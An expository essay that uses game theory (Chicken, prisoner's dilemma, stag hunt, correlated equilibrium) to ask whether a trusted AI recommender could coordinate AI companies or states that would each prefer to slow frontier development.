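# AI recommenders as correlation devices in races that no participant wants

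## Races that every participant would rather not run

In 2026 leaders of the top AI companies began saying publicly that their industry was moving too fast. On 12 September leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of such companies, describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

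Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists have found that an outside signal can sometimes coordinate rivals who remain free to ignore it. They call the source of such a signal a correlation device, and the familiar example is a traffic light. An AI system that all sides trusted might in principle do the same for AI companies or states by recommending to each how fast to go. Whether anyone would follow the recommendation depends on the kind of race they are in, and "a race that nobody wants" describes several quite different kinds.

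### Players, actions and payoffs

Suppose there are two players, companies A and B (they could also be two states). Each can either race, which means developing AI at full speed, or pace, which means holding development to a safer speed. Each company chooses without seeing the other's choice, and no court will enforce a promise by either one.

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. It includes everything the player cares about, such as revenue, prestige and the risk of a catastrophe. The same method therefore applies to a company that cares about more than winning, with different payoffs.

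In every game below, each company gets 7 if both pace and 0 if both race. The games differ only in what a company gets by racing while its rival paces and what it gets by pacing while its rival races. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Outcome | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | **7, 7** |
| A races, B paces | **9, 3** | 9, −5 | 5, −5 |
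| A paces, B races | **3, 9** | −5, 9 | −5, 5 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | **0, 0** | **0, 0** |

The cells in bold are the pure Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice, and it is pure if each player picks a single action rather than choosing at random. You can find the pure equilibria by checking, for each cell, whether either company would do better by switching while the other stays put.

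Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If both companies pace, A gets 7 but could get 9 by racing, so this is not an equilibrium. If both race, A gets 0 but could get 3 by pacing, so this is not an equilibrium either. If A races while B paces, A gets 9 and would fall to 7 by pacing, while B gets 3 and would fall to 0 by racing. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse case, in which B races and A paces. Chicken therefore has two equilibria, and each company prefers the one in which it races.

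In the prisoner's dilemma, a company's best choice does not depend on what its rival does. If the rival paces, the company gets 9 by racing and 7 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets 0 by racing and −5 by pacing. Pacing is therefore a dominated action, meaning that some alternative yields more whatever the others do. Mutual racing is an equilibrium because a company that switched to pacing would drop from 0 to −5. It is the only equilibrium because in every other outcome at least one company is pacing and would gain by racing. Yet both companies prefer mutual pacing, where each gets 7 instead of 0.

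The stag hunt comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together, though each is tempted to chase a hare alone. Mutual pacing is an equilibrium here because a company that switched to racing would get 5 instead of 7. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a company that switched to pacing would get −5 instead of 0. The outcomes where only one company races are not equilibria, since the racing company would rather pace (7 against 5) and the pacing company would rather race (0 against −5). So there are two equilibria again, but this time both companies prefer the same one, mutual pacing.

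The exact payoffs above matter much less than their order. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, makes the same point about its own payoff tables. Any payoffs in the same order give the same pure equilibria. Their sizes start to matter when a player is unsure what the rival will do.

### What the phrase leaves open

Both companies prefer 7 to 0 in all three games, so "no participant wants this race" is true of each game if it means that everyone would rather all pace than all race.

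In some races, the participants prefer racing to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, in a single round, two players who both neglect safety get 2 each and two careful players get only 1 each. Neglecting safety is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players prefer the result to mutual care. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The full game adds a risk of disaster that builds up along the way. Two players who are always careful then expect 59 each, while two who never are expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual racing becomes the worse outcome once the chance of disaster passes about 13%, so even the claim that nobody wants the race depends on an estimate of that risk.

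In Chicken and in the prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to race alone, for a payoff of 9. An executive can sincerely wish that the whole industry would slow down and still prefer that only the competitors did. The stag hunt has no such temptation, because a company does best when everybody paces.

The second half of the complaint, that nobody can slow alone, somewhat narrows which games fit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, making the claim on behalf of a state: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Taken at face value, this describes a player who does worse by pacing alone than by joining the race. That fits the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, where pacing alone yields −5 and joining the race yields 0, but not Chicken, where a company facing a determined racer does better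 to give way and take 3.

But such statements are weak evidence. A player in Chicken gains if the rival believes it will never yield, so it has a strong incentive to say that it cannot slow down. Developers' conduct is slightly better evidence, and it is mixed. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, though no law required it. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says that the lead of US companies over Chinese projects limits how far democracies can slow. Real developers therefore choose among many speeds, and the ranking of their payoffs may depend on how much they slow down. A delay shorter than a company's lead may do it little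 harm even if rivals press on, but a longer one could be its worst option.

Observers disagree about which game this is. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human abilities, is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had earlier suggested that companies which deal with each other repeatedly may also be closer to a stag hunt. The paper treats this as good news, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies races for capability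 as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the same contest between two states can fall into any of four "strategic worlds", so calling it a "race" does not establish which one applies. That depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how damaging a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is.

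### What rivals know about each other

In the stag hunt, both companies most want an outcome where both pace, but they may still race. Suppose A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*. Pacing then gives A an expected payoff of 7*p* − 5(1 − *p*), and racing gives it 5*p*, so pacing is better only if *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. A company that thinks its rival will probably pace, but is less sure than that, will race even though it would much rather not.

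Private reassurance may not remove the doubt that leads participants to race. Suppose A learns through a mutual acquaintance that B is willing to pace if A does, but B does not know that A has heard this. B may still expect A to race, and so race out of caution. A can see that, so A has reason to race too. Telling B that A has heard the news leaves a further doubt, because A may not know that B has been told. Common knowledge removes the doubt entirely. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create common knowledge at once, because everyone who hears it can see that everyone else is listening.

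Establishing common knowledge is one reason to sign an open letter whose content surprises nobody. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His wording is careful, since common knowledge that coordination may be needed does not amount to common knowledge that the others will pace.

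Common knowledge of everybody's wishes does not determine which equilibrium the players reach, either. Two companies that fully know each other's payoffs in the stag hunt still face two stable outcomes, and each must guess which one the other is heading for. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often solve such problems by settling on a focal point, an outcome that they expect each other to choose because it stands out. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The booth was better than many other meeting places only because each person could expect the other to think of it.

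In the stag hunt, mutual pacing could be focal because it is best for both companies, but mutual racing could be too if they are already racing.

Chicken is more awkward, because the more convincingly B promises to hold back, the more A gains by racing. If B will pace with probability *p*, pacing gives A 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and racing gives it 9*p*, so A should race whenever *p* is above 3/5. If the two companies are alike, the game itself also provides no basis for choosing which of them should yield.

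### The traffic light

Drivers face this last problem at busy intersections. Roth (2017), in *NETS 412*, a set of lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, models it with two drivers who arrive at an intersection from different streets. A driver who stops gets 0, and one who goes while the other stops gets 1. If both go, they crash and each gets −100.

There are two pure equilibria, in each of which one driver goes and the other waits. Both are stable but unfair, and two strangers have no way of telling which one they are in. They could instead each choose at random, which is an equilibrium if each driver is indifferent between stopping and going. This requires the other to stop with probability *q* such that *q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 0, which gives *q* = 100/101. Both drivers then wait about 98% of the time, and they crash about once in ten thousand meetings. The average payoff is 0, the same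 as for never moving.

A traffic light coordinates the two drivers, which separate coin tosses cannot do. Half the time it shows green to one driver and red to the other, and half the time the reverse. Each driver's average payoff is now one half, and the crashes stop. A driver who sees red can infer that the other has green and is about to go, so going would yield −100 and stopping yields 0. A driver who sees green can infer that the other is stopping, so going yields 1 and waiting yields 0. Each driver therefore does best by obeying the light, provided that the other obeys it too.

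Real drivers also fear a fine, but in this game the only penalty for running a red light is the collision. The light does not change any payoff or remove any option. It only gives each driver information about what the other is likely to do, which it can do because both drivers know how the colours pair up.

*Solution concepts* (2026), a set of university course slides, gives the crossing slightly different payoffs that make it a proper game of Chicken: 5 for going alone, 4 each if both stop, 1 for waiting while the other goes, and 0 each for a crash. The two AI companies' payoffs of 9, 7, 3 and 0 follow the same order, so a light would work for them too. It would tell one company, picked by a fair draw, to race and the other to pace. The company told to pace would comply because 3 is better than 0, and the company told to race would comply because 9 is better than 7. Each would average 6,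 which is less than the 7 they would get if both held back, and one of them would still be developing AI at full speed on every draw.

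## How a correlation device works

In Chicken, a traffic light would give the two companies an average payoff of 6 each, and on every draw one of them would race. Other devices do better by giving each company less information than a traffic light gives a driver.

### From announcement to choice

Suppose a mediator, here a third party that sends recommendations, has three cards. Each card has a recommendation for company A on one half and a recommendation for company B on the other. The first card reads "race" for A and "pace" for B, the second reads "pace" for A and "race" for B, and the third reads "pace" for both.

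The mediator first announces to both companies what is in the pack, which makes the odds common knowledge. It then draws one card at random, out of sight of both companies, cuts it in two and sends each company only its own half. Each company reads its half and chooses freely what to do.

Because both recommendations come from one draw, each player's half gives them some information about the other's. If A's half reads "race", B's must read "pace", since no card has "race" on both halves. If A's half reads "pace", it could come from the second card or the third, so B is equally likely to have either recommendation.

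Suppose A expects B to comply. If A's half reads "race", A gets 9 by racing and 7 by pacing. If it reads "pace", A gets 7 or 3 with equal chance by pacing, an average of 5, and 9 or 0 by racing, an average of 4.5. A does best to comply either way, and so does B, whose position is the same. Each company averages (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or 6 1/3, and neither races on a third of the draws. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) analyse this device in a Chicken game with exactly these payoffs in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*.

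### The obedience constraints

A correlated equilibrium is a distribution of joint recommendations that each player prefers to follow if the others follow theirs. To write this in symbols, let *a* be a joint outcome, *aᵢ* the part of it that belongs to player *i*, and *a₋ᵢ* the parts that belong to everyone else. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the device draws *a*, and *uᵢ*(*a*) player *i*'s payoff from it. Then *p* is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every action *aᵢ* that the device might recommend and every alternative *bᵢ*,

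Σ *p*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) × [*uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might be doing. Each of these inequalities is an obedience constraint. To check one, take all the draws in which the player receives a particular recommendation, and weight each by its probability. The recommended action must do at least as well across those draws as the alternative.

A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the device draws each player's recommendation independently, so a player learns nothing about the others' recommendations from their own. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, so every finite game also has a correlated equilibrium.

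The definition assumes that signals arrive as instructions. Real signals seldom do, but the assumption loses no generality. In a 1974 example by the economist Robert Aumann, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. One player learns only whether it picked A, and the other learns only whether it picked C. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, explain that a mediator can reproduce the outcomes of any such scheme by working out what each player would have done on seeing the original signal and privately recommending that action.

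### Every symmetric device for Chicken

Let *w* be the probability that the device recommends racing to both companies, *x* that it recommends racing only to A, *y* only to B, and *z* that it recommends pacing to both. A company that receives "race" gets 9 by racing if its rival paces and nothing otherwise. By pacing it would get 7 or 3. For A, complying is best if 9*x* ≥ 7*x* + 3*w*. The same comparison for "pace" is 7*z* + 3*y* ≥ 9*z*. With B's two constraints, these simplify to:

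- A complies with "race" if 2*x* ≥ 3*w*
- A complies with "pace" if 3*y* ≥ 2*z*
- B complies with "race" if 2*y* ≥ 3*w*
- B complies with "pace" if 3*x* ≥ 2*z*

The second and fourth constraints limit how often the device can recommend mutual pacing. A company will hold back only if its rival is likely enough to be racing. A device that always recommended pacing to both would have *y* = 0 and *z* = 1, and neither company would comply.

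The best device that treats the companies alike has *w* = 0, since mutual racing gives both a payoff of 0, and *x* = *y*. Then *z* is 1 − 2*x*, and the constraint 3*x* ≥ 2(1 − 2*x*) requires *x* to be at least 2/7. Each company's average payoff is 12*x* + 7(1 − 2*x*), or 7 − 2*x*, which is highest when *x* is 2/7. The best symmetric device therefore recommends racing to A alone with probability 2/7, racing to B alone with probability 2/7, and pacing to both with probability 3/7, which gives each company an average payoff of 6 3/7.

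| Scheme | Both race | Only A races | Only B races | Both pace | Average payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst symmetric correlated equilibrium | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Independent mixing | 4/25 | 6/25 | 6/25 | 9/25 | 5.4 |
| Public coin toss | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three cards | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 1/3 |
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 0 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 6 3/7 |
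| Too ambitious (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 8/10 | 6.8 if both complied |

Independent mixing is the equilibrium in which each company races with probability 2/5 without any signal. It produces mutual pacing more often than the three cards do, 36% of the time against 33%. The companies' expected payoffs are higher with the cards because no card has both companies racing, which happens 16% of the time when they randomise separately.

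In the last row, the designer asks for too much restraint. A company that receives "pace" can infer that there is an 8/9 probability its rival received the same recommendation. Racing would then yield 8 on average and pacing about 6.6, so the company races.

The best device also leaves very little room for error. A company told to pace believes that its rival will pace with probability exactly 3/5, the level at which racing becomes just as attractive. With the three cards, that probability is 1/2, so a company told to pace will still comply if it suspects that a rival told to race might pace instead, as long as it puts the chance of that below one in five. A cautious designer might well give up the best device's extra 2/21 of a point for this margin.

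### Why the signals are private

If the mediator published the whole card, the companies would not follow the third card, because each would see that the other had been told to pace, and would race. Under the private scheme, A is told to pace without knowing whether B is pacing or racing. A would gain by racing if B is pacing, but the danger of racing when B is also racing keeps A from doing so.

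In any game, a public device can only choose among Nash equilibria at random. Once everybody has seen the same signal and nothing else, nobody has private information, so they must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In Chicken, the companies' total payoff is 12 in each pure equilibrium and 10.8 when they mix independently, so no public signal can give both companies more than 6. Private signals raise this limit to 6 3/7.

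Recommendations can be public when one of the existing equilibria is as good as the players could wish and they only need help choosing it. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two firms that must choose a message format for their negotiating software. Each firm prefers a different format. If both use the same format, the firm that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3, but if the formats differ, each firm loses 2. A public coin toss between the two formats gives each firm 4 on average. Their total of 8 is the most that any outcome yields, so private recommendations could not increase it.

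### Bad devices and ignored devices

The obedience constraints require only that no player gains by disobeying alone, not that the device benefits anyone. Suppose the device in the first row of the table tells both companies to race with probability 1/4. A company told to race then believes there is a 2/5 probability that its rival is racing too. Racing and pacing both give it an expected payoff of 5.4, so it has no reason to disobey. A company told to pace knows that its rival is racing, so it gets 3 by pacing and would get 0 by racing. Both companies therefore comply and average 4.5 each, which is less than they would get by randomising without a device.

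That device only just satisfies the constraints, but other bad devices satisfy them with room to spare. Duffy and Feltovich also describe one that recommends mutual racing a fifth of the time and each one-sided race two-fifths of the time. It gives each company an average payoff of 4.8, and each strictly prefers to comply if the other does.

Even a good device may have no effect. If A expects B to ignore the cards, A's card contains no information about what B will do, so A has no reason to follow it. Duffy and Feltovich point out that each Nash equilibrium of the original game survives as a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the mediator sends recommendations and the players ignore them. Chicken has three of these. Introducing a device therefore adds equilibria without removing any of the old ones. Something else has to make the companies expect each other to listen. Theory alone cannot settle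 whether they will, so Duffy and Feltovich tested the game in the laboratory.

### Where the shared odds come from

According to Forges and Ray, Aumann's 1974 paper introducing these ideas was mainly about what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Agreed probabilities were a special case. But game theorists remember the paper for an example in which players could use a shared device to get 5 each in a game whose best Nash equilibrium gave them 4 2/3.

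Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, went further and argued that rational players will arrive at a correlated equilibrium even if nobody has built a device. The paper starts from a weakness in Nash equilibrium. Each player has reason to play its part only if it expects the others to play theirs. Aumann called this argument circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

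The alternative is to treat a rival's choice like any other unknown and assign it a probability. Aumann imagines a list of possible states of the world, each of which describes everything relevant, including what every player does. Each player has some information about the true state. Aumann makes two main assumptions. The first is that it is common knowledge that every player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that player's information. The second is that all players share a common prior, meaning that they would have assigned the same probabilities to the states before receiving any information.

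It follows that the players' actions form a correlated equilibrium. The state of the world corresponds to the card, and each player's information corresponds to that player's half. A player's action is the best response to each piece of information that leads to it, so it is also best on average over all of them, as the obedience constraint requires. The probabilities represent what the players do not know about each other, and no player chooses at random.

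Critics have focused on the common prior. Aumann defended it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so any differences must come from different information. The paper also shows that if players may start from different probabilities, both players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, can rationally expect to win. The same result implies that both companies in Chicken could expect a payoff of almost 9, each confident that the other would give way.

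Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that this argument does not follow from Bayesian principles. Gul considers two ways to read the list of states. If the list only describes what the players now believe about each other, there was never an earlier moment at which they held a prior, and it means nothing to say that they shared one. If the players really did hold a prior at an earlier moment, Gul calls the theory "distinctively non-Bayesian". It then also requires players to hold beliefs about their own future actions, which Gul finds problematic too.

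The dispute over the common prior assumption has continued. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) sides largely with the critics and calls Aumann's defence purely formal. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) tries to give the assumption a meaning in situations that have no earlier stage. Others reach Aumann's conclusion by different routes. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) derives correlated equilibrium from a version of the principle that rules out risk-free profits in betting and finance, with a weaker assumption about priors. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) shows that correlated equilibrium is the only concept that meets a list of requirements on the recommendations themselves. For example, recommendations should never include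 a dominated action, and advice that suits each of two possible games should also suit a player who does not know which of them is being played.

Gul's objection weakens the claim that rational players will coordinate unaided much more than it weakens the case for a deliberate device. When a mediator announces the contents of the pack, there is a real earlier stage, and the companies need to agree only about the pack, not about every relevant feature of the world. Duffy and Feltovich cite this as a reason to study correlated equilibrium with an explicit mediator. The problem returns, though, if one company doubts that the mediator draws from the pack it announced.

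### Signing up before the draw

So far each company has read its recommendation before deciding whether to comply. Suppose instead that it must decide beforehand either to sign up and do whatever the device recommends, or to stay out and choose its own action without seeing a recommendation. A distribution that makes everyone willing to sign up, provided the others do, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In symbols, for every player *i* and every fixed action *bᵢ*,

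Σ *p*(*a*) × [*uᵢ*(*a*) − *uᵢ*(*bᵢ*, *a₋ᵢ*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over all outcomes. The player compares compliance with one fixed action across every draw at once, so a good draw can make up for a bad one.

Forges and Ray give an example with two players and three actions each. Eliminating dominated actions step by step leaves a single outcome, in which each player gets 3, and this is the only correlated equilibrium. Suppose instead that a device chooses with equal probability among three outcomes with payoffs (3, 3), (7, 2) and (2, 7). A player who signs up gets 4 on average, while a player who stays out when the other signs up gets at most 2 2/3, so both would sign up. But if the first player could see the recommendation that leads to a payoff of 2 and still choose another action, switching would give that player 4. The scheme therefore works only if something binds the players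 to their recommendations after the draw.

In Chicken this kind of commitment achieves nothing new. A company that always races behaves differently from a compliant one only when the device recommends pacing. The condition for preferring to sign up over always racing is therefore the same as the obedience constraint for "pace", and the same reasoning applies to "race". Forges and Ray note that correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium coincide in every game in which each player has two actions. They can differ when players have more options, as AI developers do when they choose among many speeds. In some economic models of competing firms and of contributions to public goods, correlated equilibrium does no better than Nash equilibrium, but coarse correlated equilibrium does substantially better. Companies can get that improvement only if they can make binding promises.

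### Learning to coordinate without a mediator

Players who meet repeatedly can reach correlated play without a mediator or a theory of each other's reasoning. Hart and Mas-Colell prove this in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* for a rule they call regret-matching. Suppose A paced in the last round. A calculates what it would have earned if it had raced in every round in which it paced, with B's choices unchanged. If racing would have earned more, A switches to racing with a probability proportional to the average amount it missed. Otherwise it continues to pace.

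Say A has paced in ten rounds. If B paced in eight of them, A earned 62 and would have earned 72 by racing, so A may switch. If B paced in only five, A earned 50 and would have earned 45 by racing, so A keeps pacing.

If every player follows this rule, the frequencies of the joint outcomes converge, with probability one, to the set of correlated equilibria. This happens because a player has no regrets when its obedience constraints hold with past frequencies in place of the device's probabilities. The players' shared history replaces the cards as the means of coordination. Each player needs to know its own payoffs and everyone's past actions, but not the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's follow-up paper, *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, modifies the rule for players who know only their own available actions and the payoffs they have received so far.

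The theorem guarantees only that play approaches the set of equilibria, which includes the bad ones, and play need not settle on any one of them. The result also concerns the very long run. Companies racing to develop a new technology do not get to play the same round thousands of times, and some of the outcomes they worry about would prevent any further rounds.

### Computing a device

A designer who knows the payoffs can calculate the best device by finding the probabilities of the joint outcomes that maximise the total payoff while satisfying the obedience constraints. The total payoff and the constraints are linear in those probabilities, so this is a linear program, for which fast solution methods exist. For Chicken, the program has four unknowns and four obedience constraints, and its solution is the device that yields 6 3/7.

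For games in which everyone moves once, the time needed to find a correlated equilibrium grows only as a polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Nash equilibria are harder to find. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a generally efficient method. The payoff table itself can become very large, though, since ten companies with five possible speeds each have nearly ten million joint outcomes.

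A race with several stages is a much harder case, because a full plan must specify a move for every situation a player might face, and the number of such plans grows exponentially with the length of the game. Cheval and colleagues consider a mediator who gives each player a full plan at the start. They prove that finding any correlated equilibrium of this sort is a PPAD problem, which settles a question open since at least 2008. Finding a good equilibrium is harder. Horn showed earlier in 2026 that deciding whether some equilibrium exceeds a given total payoff is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can work in general. Finding an equilibrium is easier if the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player has to make it.

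The timing of signals also changes what a device can achieve. Forges and Ray repeat an example in which the first player can either stop at once, which gives each player 3, or continue to a second stage. In that stage the players must coordinate on one of two outcomes, with payoffs (7, 2) and (2, 7), and they get nothing if they fail. If the mediator gives out full plans at the start, the second player can never average more than 3, because a first player who learned that the plan led to a payoff of 2 would stop instead. If a public coin is tossed after the first player decides to continue, each player averages 4.5. More elaborate mediators for multi-stage games also collect reports from the players during play.

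### How much correlation can add

*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) measures the benefit of a device with two ratios, for games in which no payoff is negative. The mediation value is the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in any Nash equilibrium. The enforcement value is the highest total payoff in any outcome divided by the highest in any correlated equilibrium, so it measures what the players lose because the device can only advise them. In the Chicken game here, the highest total is 12 in a Nash equilibrium, 12 6/7 with a device and 14 with mutual pacing. Advice therefore raises the total by about 7%, and the power to compel would raise it by about another 9%.

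For two players with two actions each, Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value cannot exceed 4/3. Some versions of Chicken come close to this limit. Suppose a player gets 100 for racing alone, 99 for mutual pacing, 1 for giving way, and 0 for mutual racing. The two players' total payoff is then 101 in each pure equilibrium and 133 1/3 with the three cards. Correlation is most valuable here because racing alone is only slightly better than mutual pacing, and giving way is nearly as bad as mutual racing.

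The mediation value has no upper limit once a game with two players and two actions each gains a third player, or a third action for one player. Ashlagi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two actions each in which every Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of zero, while a device that draws one of four outcomes with equal probability gives them an expected total of 4.25. The enforcement value has no upper limit even with two players and two actions each, so in some games advice achieves only a tiny fraction of the total payoff that compulsion could.

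These results concern extreme cases and do not show what a device would add in a typical contest. In some standard models it adds nothing. Forges and Ray cite a proof that when firms with constant costs and linear demand compete by choosing how much to produce, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. However, the mediation value compares a device with the best Nash equilibrium, which players may not reach without help, so it can understate the benefit. If the two companies in Chicken would otherwise randomise independently, the best device raises their payoffs by 19% rather than 7%.

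## Which kinds of race a recommendation can change

A well-designed correlation device raises both companies' payoffs in Chicken. For the other games, we consider what the simplest kind of mediator could do. This is a recommender that only sends advice. It collects no reports, shares no other information and never acts for anyone.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a recommender tells company A to pace on some draws. As before, let *z* be the probability that it recommends pacing to both companies and *y* the probability that it recommends racing only to B. When A obeys "pace" instead of racing, it gives up 2 if B paces (7 against 9) and 5 if B races (−5 against 0). A's obedience constraint is therefore

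−2*z* − 5*y* ≥ 0.

Probabilities cannot be negative, so this holds only if *z* and *y* are both zero, which means the recommender can never tell A to pace. The same argument applies to B, so the only correlated equilibrium has both companies racing on every draw.

The proof works for any dominated action in any game. One obedience constraint compares the dominated action with the action that always pays more, so every payoff difference in it is negative. The constraint multiplies each difference by a probability and requires the sum to be at least zero, which is possible only if all those probabilities are zero. So no correlated equilibrium includes a recommendation to take the dominated action.

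A signal helps a player by changing its beliefs about what the others will do, but a player with a dominant action would make the same choice whatever it believed, however intelligent or trusted the recommender is. Asking the companies to sign up before the draw does not help either, because each would still do better by staying out and racing. Someone has to change the payoffs or make promises binding, which some mediators that act for the players can do.

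One player that always races is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose company A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and company B has those of the stag hunt. A will race regardless of the recommendation. B knows this, and would get −5 by pacing and 0 by racing, so it races too, although it would be willing to pace with a company that had the same payoffs as its own.

### The stag hunt and Chicken

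In the stag hunt, pacing is better than racing by 2 if the rival paces and worse by 5 if the rival races. A's obedience constraint for "pace" is 2*z* ≥ 5*y*, so when A is told to pace, the probability that B is also told to pace must be at least 5/7. A recommender that always tells both companies to pace satisfies this because *y* = 0. It also gives each company 7, the highest payoff in the game, so private signals and random draws are unnecessary.

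The constraint assumes that B follows the recommendation. If A is unsure of that, the same 5/7 threshold applies to A's own estimate of the chance that B will pace, as it did without a recommender. The recommender succeeds only if it moves each company's estimate past 5/7.

The recommender does not need complete trust to do this. Suppose A thinks that B has an even chance of pacing without any advice, which is too low for A to pace. If A now thinks that B will follow the recommendation with probability *h* and otherwise behave as before, A's estimate of the chance that B will pace rises to *h* + (1 − *h*)/2. This reaches 5/7, the level A needs in order to pace, when *h* is 3/7. A recommender could therefore be enough even if each company expects the other to follow it less than half the time. If A is instead certain that B will race whenever it ignores the advice, *h* must be 5/7.

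*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of a state reasoning the same way. In the example, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% risk of losing control of the system. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds. If something convinced the United States that the chance of China building was below 10%, it would hold back, even if its values and the technology stayed the same.

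In Chicken, the recommender mainly decides who yields. Under the best symmetric device for the running example, one company still races on four draws in seven. Between states, that could mean asking one government to accept second place in a military technology because of a random draw. The government would comply if it were sure that the other side would race regardless and that a collision would be worse than coming second. But it would still have an incentive to look stubborn beforehand.

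### First-mover advantage against shared risk

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) offer a simple way to tell two of these games apart. Two countries each choose a baseline path (pacing) or an accelerated path (racing) to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. One of the two is certain to get there first. That country receives *F*, and the other receives a smaller amount *S*. If both choose the same speed, their chances are equal. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability *k*, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose *c*, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse or war.

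Racing against a country that paces therefore brings an expected gain of

*v* = (1/2 − *k*)(*F* − *S*),

at the price of *c*. If *v* is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a stag hunt, and mutual pacing becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual racing. With *F* = 20, *S* = 4 and *k* = 1/4, the gain *v* is 4. Mutual pacing gives each country 12. Racing alone gives 13 if the shared cost is 3, but only 11 if it is 5.

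These payoffs also determine how confident a recommender would have to make each country that its rival will pace. Pacing is better than racing by *c* − *v* if the rival paces and worse by *v* if the rival races, so a country will pace if it thinks its rival will pace with probability at least *v*/*c*. In the example, a country must be 80% confident if the shared cost is 5, but only 25% confident if it is 16. When the cost is barely larger than the gain, mutual pacing is still an equilibrium, but even slight doubt about the rival would lead a country to race.

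Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic for AGI because, in their model, it would require acceleration to have a negative cost. But this follows from their assumption that one racing country creates as much danger as two, which they list among the model's limitations. If the shared cost were instead 3 when one country races and 8 when both do, a country would get 13 from racing alone, 12 if both pace themselves, 5 if only the other races, and 4 if both race. These payoffs make the race a game of Chicken, so their model does not rule out Chicken for a technology that becomes more dangerous with each additional racer.

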